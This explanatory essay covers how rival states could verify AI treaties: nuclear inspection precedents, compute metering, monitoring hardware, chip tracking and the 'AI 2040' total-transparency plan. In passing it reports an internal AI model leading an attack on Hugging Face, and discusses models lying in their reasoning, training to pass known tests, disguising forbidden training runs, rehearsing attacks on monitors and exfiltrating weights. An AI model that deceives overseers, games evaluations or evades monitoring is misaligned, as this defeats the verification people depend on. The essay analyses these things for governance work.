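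Inspectors also remember what they see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a duty to protect the secrets it learns during nuclear inspections. According to an IAEA report quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), since 1970 there had been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure and no complaint of one from an inspected government. This is the agency's own account, but it covers a very large amount of information. But the CIA did penetrate inspection teams in Iraq, and a government with powerful enemies is likely to give that case more weight than the IAEA's record.

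A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody invokes it. According to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, states have historically not called for formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. For AI, AMC Insights proposes having unusual readings from computing monitors trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect than chemical plants because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its secret design. Inspectors still need to check, since a state that has promised to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Engineers have proposed using an information barrier, a device that compares the detector's measurement with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

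The INF Treaty's missile sensor took a similar approach. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the sensor told them apart by the neutrons they emitted, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

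In practice, nobody has gone much further. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that American agreements with Moscow focused on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

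This kind of verification is difficult partly because both sides have to trust the same device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass everything. Pass-or-fail answers can also reveal more than they seem to. Suppose inspectors could ask whether a warhead contained more than a certain mass of plutonium, and could choose a new mass each time. If each question halved the range of possible masses, ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties therefore have to agree on the question beforehand and limit how often inspectors can ask it.

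*Quantifying Privacy* requires any such method to accept real warheads, reject fakes and keep the design secret. It measures privacy by how much the inspector learns, given what the inspector already knew. A device that is safe to use with a poorly informed inspector could therefore be dangerous with a well-informed one.

### Sealed declarations

States may also refuse to declare their weapons sites because talks could collapse after they have handed over the list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to declare everything at the start but reveal it in stages.

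The method uses cryptographic commitments, which work much like sealed envelopes. The state writes a complete list of its sites, adds random digits to each entry, and computes a short code for each one. The code commits the state to the entry's contents without revealing them, and the random digits prevent a rival from guessing the contents and testing the guess against the code. The state hands over all the codes at once. When it later reveals an entry, the rival recomputes the code and checks that it matches.

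Suppose a state commits to a list of 60 sites and agrees to reveal ten a year. If talks break down after the first year, its rival has learned the location of only ten. The state also cannot add a site to the list after learning that the rival's satellites have found it. It can still leave a site off the list from the start, so inspectors have to look for sites that match no entry.

### The Oxford scheme for AI

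Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, apply these ideas to AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They examine which agreements states could verify under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

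Their findings are more hopeful than those assumptions might suggest.

| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
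| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

States can already verify pooled projects because joint institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. Weapons are the hardest to verify because they move around, are used for secret work, and run software that few armies would let a rival monitor.

The conclusion about data centres would matter most to an agreement between rivals. Satellites cannot show what the computers inside are doing, so Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides inspect and trust.

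Ben Harack, the report's lead author, explains the process in *AI Verification*. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls the state that has to show its compliance the prover and the state checking it the verifier. They would proceed as follows:

1. The prover runs its computations in its own data centre. Monitoring hardware produces cryptographic commitments to them, which the verifier can trust but cannot read.
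2. The prover later takes the underlying data to the neutral data centre, where machines compare it with the commitments. If the prover has changed the data, they will not match.
3. Agreed software tests whether the computations followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The main advantage of software over human inspectors is that both sides can examine it beforehand and make sure it keeps nothing it doesn't need. The software can also protect the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. If the prover saw the questions in advance, it could also train the model merely to pass the test.

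Parts of this process already exist. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic on a demonstration where the participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack says such work depends on technologies like confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. He thinks confidential computing is good enough for regulating commercial models, but warns that it would be foolhardy to rely on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

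Even the more secure version would prove only that an agreed test had run on the right data. Harack suggests developers could show that their models will not lie to customers or regulators in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That would require a test that reliably detects such lies, which secure hardware cannot provide. MIRI, an American research institute that favours international limits on AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that AI systems' abilities are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them.

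### What an inspector would need to know

A rule about the size of training runs avoids this problem because it requires counting operations rather than judging what a model can do. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report.

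Suppose the two governments set the limit at 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. It uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The size of the run is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

An inspector could calculate this from four figures, each of which would also interest a rival.

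| Figure | Why the inspector needs it | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | To find the site's total capacity | How much computing power the state could mobilise, and how valuable the site is as a target |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | To convert chip time into operations | Which chips the state can make or buy, and whether export controls are working |
| 40% used | To exclude idle capacity | How well the laboratory runs its machines and how much room it has to improve |
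| 30 days | To find the total for the run | How quickly the laboratory works, and when to expect its next model |

The run is only 4% above the limit. If the laboratory had used 38% of its capacity instead of 40%, it would not have needed to declare the run. An inspector with rough figures could easily reach the wrong answer. If each of the four figures could be 5% too high or too low, the inspector's estimate could be as much as 19% too low or 22% too high. The parties would have to either accept uncertainty about runs close to the limit or exchange more precise figures, which would reveal more.

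Disclosing only the total number of operations could still reveal what percentage of its capacity the laboratory used. The rival might estimate the number of chips from the site's power supply, identify the chip model from purchase records, and learn the run's dates from changes in power use. It could then divide the total by the most operations those chips could have performed in that time. Stating only that the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations is safer, because the same rival would learn only that the laboratory had used more than about 39% of its capacity.

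However, the inspector can trust this statement only if they know that the meter covered every chip. This makes the number of chips the hardest of the four figures to hide. Software can keep the laboratory's efficiency and working methods private, but convincing a rival that every chip was counted will usually reveal how many there are.

### Filterability and the feedback loop

Daley says monitors need a property he calls filterability. Evidence of compliance should be separable from other secrets, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant secrets would not be enough. Daley builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over collected information.

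Under Daley's proposal, a joint technical body would specify what each monitoring channel could reveal besides compliance. It would test whether information leaks when inspectors repeat questions or combine the answers with other data. It would also limit how long anyone keeps the records and give the inspected state an audit trail. These measures would not control what the rival's intelligence agencies learned elsewhere.

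Some proposals for AI treaties take a very different approach. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires a joint body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Each government could judge the evidence for itself, with help from its intelligence services. That makes it harder for the joint body to mislead either of them, but it also means the body can't filter what passes between the two states that have most to fear from each other.

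Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows how to measure and reduce leaks in six bounded verification tasks. He does not think this shows that sensitive information can be filtered out across a whole regime when one party is a hostile state. That state could combine the results of thousands of checks with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A series of innocuous totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of chip failures might reveal how reliable its rival's computing power is.

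The amount of information that leaks is also a poor guide to the damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a program that handles confidential data on behalf of people who want to leak some of it and can co-ordinate with the recipient. Even if they can send very little, they may choose the most harmful facts. A thousand pages of temperature readings might be useless to an enemy, but a single yes or no could reveal whether a data centre was running a country's air defences, so a good average privacy score would not reassure the data centre's owner.

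Daley describes a feedback loop in which these fears can reinforce one another. A state worries about what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it provides less. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more access and worsens the original fear.

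Better AI can speed up the loop because software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find other secrets. Records that seem harmless today may reveal more to a future system. In the invented example from the first section, better shielding reduced the host's inspection loss from 9 to 4, which made an agreement worth having. If the rival's software later extracted enough from stored records to raise the loss to 6, the host would be better off without the agreement.

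Daley does not measure the loop, and the history of the test ban only partly supports him. Better seismology helped reduce the number of inspections the United States wanted, but not enough to close the gap with the Soviet offer. The outcome for AI probably depends on whether monitoring improves faster at revealing what the parties agreed to check or at revealing everything else.

Daley recommends that governments test monitoring methods before they settle their negotiating positions. They would agree on which kinds of cheating to consider, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping sensitive methods secret. An international Group of Scientific Experts did something similar for nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. That took two decades, and Daley thinks AI will require much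 shorter cycles.

### How close the technology is

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, finds that the hardware most useful for treaties is also the least mature. He rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips on a four-point scale, from ones governments could use today to ones still speculative.

Cloud companies' billing records can already be used. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover computers outside the cloud or reveal when a customer has spread work among several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in tests covering ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Power meters can find a large computing site but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training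 from a climate simulation. Ansari knows of no published estimate of how often they would raise false alarms, so it would be risky to let them trigger inspections automatically.

A meter inside each chip would be a much more direct way to answer the question in the worked example. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can get at them through the chip's built-in software. A tamper-resistant meter would need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. During those five and a half to eight years, algorithms, chips and the companies that make them would all continue to change.

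The Oxford group's five-year estimate conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the group's plan relies on monitoring hardware that data centres can install without waiting for new chips to replace the old ones. Other researchers are trying to shorten the wait further. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment, including network taps, that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides trust. This could avoid the problem that has troubled designers of information barriers for warheads.

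Somebody would still have to check these records. One method is to rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs, chosen in proportion to the computing they used. If 300 jobs all pass, monitors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the recorded computing broke the rules. But for a data centre like the one in the worked example, 1% of a year's computing is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a single model. Monitors would need about 3,000 checks to lower the 1% to 0.1%, or they could concentrate on the largest jobs.

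When a check fails, the cause may be a fault or a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which sets out the same approach as *A System Overview*, says the two sides must agree beforehand on steps that each disclose more, ending with a finding of technical error or malice. It also warns that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment. MIRI doubts that existing AI chips are secure enough against the best-resourced states. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it is for the IAEA, since no device can resist every attack. That standard is realistic if the other side will act on the evidence.

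Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this equipment. These are mathematical proofs that convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They are best suited to statements about a computation itself, such as whether a program ran correctly. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that some claims about an AI system's output depend on outside evidence, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Earlier research has found limits on how quickly a verifier can check such claims, even when nothing needs to stay secret.

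Fujimoto and Benz go further and argue that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron count that distinguished the two Soviet missiles. An outside expert could repeat that measurement and compare it with an objective standard. Researchers cannot yet examine an AI model and produce evidence of its future behaviour that all experts would accept. This objection is strong against agreements about what models may do, but much weaker against limits on the size of training runs, which monitors can measure.

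Auditors of AI companies face some of the same difficulties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits by how much deception they can withstand. At one of the lower grades, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The highest grade is meant to expose deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, and the paper suggests that checking cooperation between the United States and China may ultimately require it. Auditors should learn more by examining a model's inner workings than by seeing only its answers, but companies are reluctant to give them that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that extra data or computing power could make some important audits possible without it.

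All these methods require monitors to know where the computers are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into monitoring known sites, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically manageable, because inspectors can switch off a known site in the worst case and chip production depends on a few companies that governments can watch. They do not consider whether governments would agree to these measures.

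Finding hidden chips is likely to be the first part of verification to fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public sources to locate data centres containing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. It could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but that leaves hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, with no known owner.

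According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the rate in the worked example, 10,000 chips would need 300 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms let a laboratory train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the same chips could do it in 30 days. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, which would make the search even harder.

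Monitoring computing power would also miss some of the most important advances in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, so a lasting halt would have to cover all three. A meter can count operations without revealing how a laboratory trains its models. But to check for a better algorithm, inspectors would need to know what researchers were working on, which is often the secret the laboratory most wants to protect.

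## The case for opening AI research almost completely

If AI laboratories published their algorithms, inspectors would have far fewer secrets to expose. The non-profit AI Futures Project recommends this in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

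Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its writers' individual estimates of the chance that it will happen range from only 3% to 15%, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

### Four levels of openness

A supplement to the scenario compares four ways of handling research secrets. All four require each government to be able to verify how the other uses its computing power. They also require that model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, be safe from theft by foreign states, and that the public keep its access to advanced models.

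| Option | What outsiders would see | Could developers train new models? | Algorithmic advances that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, almost at once | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved and partly censored | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | About 14% |
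| Ban on compute-intensive AI research | Declarations of computing power, backed by physical inspections | No | No estimate |

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but sometimes go home, and they can carry algorithms out in their heads. Algorithmic security stops this by keeping both researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Each government would then have to trust auditors it could hardly question. Even under total transparency, about a third of advances would not leak, because some consist of large datasets that would stay secret.

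The AI Futures Project calls these percentages very rough guesses, says its staff are not security experts, and invites experts to make their own forecasts. Its case for total transparency depends partly on the gap between 67% and 47%. If researchers would leak nearly half the advances anyway, publishing everything gives away only another 20 percentage points. If a well-run closed site leaked 20% instead, the gap would be more than twice as large.

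### How total research transparency would work

The preferred option separates inference data centres from research data centres. Inference data centres run finished models, including chatbots and most AI agents, for the public. Anyone can send them a request, but only the outputs of approved models may leave. Research data centres train new models and run experiments. Technology companies would still own and operate them, several to a campus. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its work.

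The logs and other research records would go into three databases:

- An opaque database holds the model weights, the models' internal calculations, some of the training data and some technical settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- A transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out. Only people inside the site can read it directly.
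- A public database records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do there and what the public asks.

Any member of the public could request an item from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report. The item or report would then go into the public database, where anyone could read it for free. People could also buy computing time at the site and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

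The site would send out at most about 1 megabyte of data a second, and users would bid for shares of that capacity. Wealthy users could therefore decide which questions the site answered first, but they could not keep the answers to themselves.

The limit is there mainly to make it hard to steal model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. At 1 megabyte a second it would take a million seconds to leave:

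1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 11.6 days

A thief who controlled the whole connection could steal the model in under two weeks, which is why the AI Futures Project describes the cap as only one layer of defence. Stealing the weights by hiding them in 1% of the traffic would take more than three years. The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithms, since a thief could copy out 100 megabytes of code in under two minutes. It also doesn't cover the much faster connection that carries finished weights to the inference data centres, so that connection needs its own protection.

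### Why publish so much

The AI Futures Project favors openness mainly because governments would make better decisions about safety. A developer might have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough to train or release. At present, officials who want an informed opinion on a safety case have to rely largely on the developer's own staff, who have an interest in the answer. Competitors could point out mistakes, but they might all oppose rules that would hurt the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and other outsiders could look for mistakes too.

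Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes how outsiders now have to get information from AI companies. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to decide in advance what might matter and show how each question bore on that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When METR could talk to more people, they raised considerations it had missed.

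That is good evidence that limited access makes evaluation worse. It doesn't show that everyone needs access, because giving METR more freedom to ask questions and consult other experts would have solved much of the problem.

Openness should also reduce what a company gains from secret advances. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, because people can check it for signs of deception. But each company has a reason to investigate more powerful methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor develops them first. If every company could see the others' research, none would need to investigate these methods as a precaution, and a company that succeeded would have to share the advantage immediately.

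How much this openness would slow research is uncertain. A company that saw a new method first could still release a product before its competitors, and a larger stock of chips might keep it ahead. Open publication has also driven much of AI's progress. One critic of Plan A points to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which Google published and its competitors built on. Plan A therefore includes separate limits on algorithmic research, and most of its planned progress comes from using more computing power.

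Publishing the logs would also let more people look for cheating. A company trying to disguise a forbidden training run might predict what a few overworked auditors would check, but it could not predict every analysis that outsiders might try. Outsiders would help most when the logs were complete but the violation was ambiguous, as with an experiment that stretched the rules. They could not check a secret data centre, which would publish no logs.

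Seeing a rival's behaviour sooner can even make co-operation harder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory paper about two firms in a race that ends in disaster unless they stop. If each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation. At moderate levels of trust, a little more transparency may therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have. If detection is faster still, stopping becomes self-enforcing. At low levels of trust, the firms always race to disaster. The result gives some support to very open arrangements over half-open ones, but it raises doubts about a plan meant to work between governments that barely trust each other.

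The AI Futures Project also hopes to prevent anyone from secretly training a model to serve a company or government against its users. Outsiders could look for signs of this in the published code and other training records. But in the discussion of the project's *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a project researcher acknowledges that most training data would stay in the opaque database, so only AI systems could examine it in full. Another participant would rather have the weights than the code and data, because many current methods of examining a model need them. The project opposes releasing weights because removing a finished model's safeguards takes much less computing power than training a new model from published code.

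It also concedes that automatic publication could discourage companies from doing research that could make them look bad, such as testing whether their models misbehave. Companies might prefer studies likely to have reassuring results.

### What a secret project would gain

A government running a secret AI programme could also use the published algorithms. In a reply to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of criticism, one of the project's researchers assumes that such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. He estimates a roughly 10% chance that it would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

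An invented example shows how much depends on the pace of open research. Suppose that algorithms became 100 times more efficient during the deal, and that a leak of 67% gave the secret project 67% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. Its algorithms would become 100^0.67, or about 22, times more efficient. With a thirtieth of the chips, it could do about 73% as much as the leading companies could before the deal. With a leak of 47%, it could do only about 29% as much.

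If regulators held the improvement to a factor of ten, a 67% leak would make the secret project's algorithms less than five times more efficient and bring it to about 16% of the old leaders' capacity. In this example, slowing algorithmic progress helps more than choosing filtered over total transparency. The example assumes that the secret project discovers nothing itself and that published methods work equally well on fewer chips. Many methods probably work less well on fewer chips, which would leave the project weaker than the example suggests.

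The AI Futures Project therefore proposes to deal with leaks mainly by limiting the discovery of new algorithms. This requires regulators to recognise important advances. One critic imagines an Indian company releasing a model that its own regulator has approved and that seems slightly cleverer than its rivals, though standard tests show no difference. American officials receive complaints about this model and many others from other countries, and have to decide which complaints matter. Publishing the research would give these officials more information, but also more arguments to sort through.

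Another critic, writing in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, wants to restrict publication instead, as the United States has restricted sensitive work on military radar. He argues that researchers may eventually find an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware, and that monitoring large data centres would then no longer be enough. Under his proposal, only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work, and Chinese and American officials would be present in each other's laboratories.

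A member of the project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of the efficient algorithm, and that either could then use it in secret. Keeping research from the public would make it harder for small groups to misuse the research, but would do much less to reassure the two governments about each other.

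A secret project might also be worthwhile even if it was unlikely to succeed. The AI Futures Project argues that a government would have no reason to start one with less than a 10% chance of winning. A reader of its blog replied that China would gain just from the deal slowing American progress. A small, inexpensive secret project would then be worth adding for its chance of winning, unless the expected punishment for being caught outweighed both benefits.

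Published research also cannot be taken back. By the project's estimate, the deal is about as likely as not to collapse by 2040. If it did, many more laboratories around the world would know how to build advanced AI than if the leading companies had kept their methods to themselves.

### Who gives up the most

Séb Krier, the critic whom the project answers, objected that total transparency would remove the commercial incentive to invent new algorithms. The project agrees and calls this "a feature, not a bug". It expects the policy to reduce AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run.

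Those companies would have strong reasons to resist. One participant in that discussion expects them to use their influence with governments to obstruct or evade the rules, and expects the governments' own economic interests to favor this too. Planned Obsolescence supports total transparency but expects a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors, because under total transparency the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

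The United States would lose the most because it is ahead. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts its lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China would feel threatened enough to accept such intrusive terms. Some commentators in Mowshowitz's round-up think China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Open research would probably make the bargain more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the leading state would suffer much of the loss of security from granting access at the start, before it knew whether its rival would comply.

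It is not entirely clear how much total transparency matters to Plan A. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, lists it as the plan's second principle, after buying time. But in the discussion of the reply to Krier, another researcher on the project says that it is not "load bearing" and that the plan could work with filtered transparency. This flexibility makes Plan A easier to negotiate, but a filtered version would lose much of the public scrutiny that the project considers the main benefit.

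### The monitoring that openness still needs

Publishing research does not remove the need for verification. The two governments would still have to locate the world's large stocks of AI chips, audit the data centres that used them and monitor the hardware, which brings back the problems described in the previous section. They would also have to make sure that nobody secretly trained models in inference data centres or used the models there for unauthorised AI research.

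This monitoring would reach far beyond the laboratories. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that equipment on the data centres' optical connections would let governments read almost everything people asked an AI. According to the essay, Plan A would allow computers equivalent to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100s worldwide to process requests without keeping any record. Up to another 100 million could keep records of only some requests, and up to 100 billion would have no such privacy protection. At those limits, only about a millionth of the computing power would offer users full privacy. One of the project's researchers replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that most alternatives would give governments even more scope for surveillance.

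The essay supports letting outsiders see how companies train AI, but mainly criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators think it is dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two countries' leaders settle the matter through bargaining and threats over the phone. Meanwhile, each side can destroy the other's AI computing power. The essay argues that governments would want agreed rules for such disputes before making themselves so vulnerable.

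The project's researcher answered that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited critics to suggest something more formal. He may be right that it would be better, but an open record shows only that a company is using a disputed method. Governments can agree on that and still disagree about whether the method is too dangerous.

### Sharing models instead of research

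A more modest proposal, internal model transparency, would require companies to share their finished models but let them keep their methods secret. Once a company let its own staff use a new model, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at rival companies.

Opening AI research is meant to weaken the incentive to automate it. Suppose Anthropic builds the best programming model and uses it to overtake Google DeepMind in scientific AI. If DeepMind could combine the same model with its own scientific data, it could keep up or even pull ahead. Companies would then have less reason to spend heavily on automating research, since their competitors would share many of the benefits. Companies do value such access. OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's programming tool before the release of GPT-5, and in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models as a result.

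Sharing internal models would also let outsiders test them for dangerous behaviour before the public could use them. An OpenAI model intended only for internal research led the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and safety teams elsewhere might have noticed problems that OpenAI missed. *AI 2040* makes a milder recommendation, to narrow the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer the public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticises *AI 2040*, supports that recommendation.

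The United States could adopt the rule without waiting for China, whereas total research transparency depends on an international agreement. But Chinese laboratories could then keep automating their own research while American companies gave up part of their lead. The proposal's supporters say that if China joined, American officials would only need to check that any model available to researchers at a Chinese laboratory was also available to American researchers.

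That check is hard because officials would first have to know that the model existed. A laboratory could reserve its best model for a small secret team and share the second best. It could also give competitors a weakened copy, which would be hard to prove without testing the original inside the laboratory. Even without deception, it could keep competitors away by charging high prices. The original proposal acknowledges the problems of weakened copies and high prices, and admits that the American government currently lacks the technical capacity to enforce rules on models that companies use internally.

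The proposal could also speed up AI development at first, by giving companies that had fallen behind the tools to catch up. Companies would still have a commercial reason to build better programming models, which earn a great deal of money. Rivals could see what a shared model did, but not how much computing power went into it or whether its developer had used a forbidden method, so a treaty that limited either would still need inspectors.

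## The case against relying on a rival's openness

Sceptics doubt that a state should stake its security on what a rival chooses to show it, whether that is a yearly declaration or a whole database of research. Some think arms control between hostile states nearly always fails. Others accept that it worked for missiles but think the leading state in AI has too little reason to take part.

### Why a leader might refuse

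The strategist Colin Gray, who published *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* in 1992, thought hostile states arm because of their political aims. In his view, agreements become possible when the hostility eases, but by then the states want fewer weapons anyway. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies this argument to a century of agreements. One example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to stop adding missiles once it had no American defences to overcome. Instead it greatly increased the number and lethality of its warheads. The officials' reasoning also implied that Russia would build more missiles when the United States left the treaty in 2002, but the two countries went on to sign an agreement reducing their forces.

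Dodge also points out that the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and put off modernising its arsenal, and that none of its adversaries did the same. This is a good reason not to expect a rival to copy unilateral restraint, but a weaker argument against an exchange of information, in which each side can stop disclosing if the other stops.

Gray's claim is hard to test, because after any agreement someone can say that relations must already have been improving. Still, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can even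 make an agreement easier to reach. Governments do not need good intentions either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and its own advantage together when it negotiated the ABM Treaty.

Daley's objection is narrower and harder to answer. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large AI training runs. Both might want this if neither expected a short lead to last. But if a large lead could become permanent, the leader would have no reason to warn the follower and give it time to respond.

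Suppose the leader values lasting dominance at 100 and warnings about its rival's projects at 10. It thinks it has a 30% chance of dominance if it keeps quiet and a 15% chance if it gives warning. It would lose 15 and gain 10 by exchanging warnings, so it refuses. If it thought the chances were only 10% and 5%, it would lose 5 and gain 10, so it would accept. Better monitoring would not change its refusal in the first case, because the leader objects to warning its rival.

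Recent evidence suggests that leads in AI are short. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress made co-operation more rational for Washington than racing.

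Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), by contrast, think in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI systems doing their own research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, the gap between today's models is a poor guide to whether the next lead will last, and a president deciding whether to share warnings would have to rely on a forecast. A leader who expects to be further ahead next year may also wait. Weisiger describes a basic trade-off between the shared benefits of co-operating and each side's wish for the best possible terms.

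### Who loses more from openness

Chinese officials have argued for years, mostly in debates about nuclear weapons, that transparency hurts the weaker side. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, told a Russian newspaper that American hostility obliged China to keep the size of its arsenal ambiguous, as the journalist Kinling Lo reported. According to China Daily, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, later argued at the United Nations that because China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, enough of its limited force has to survive an attack to retaliate, and that ambiguity helps it survive.

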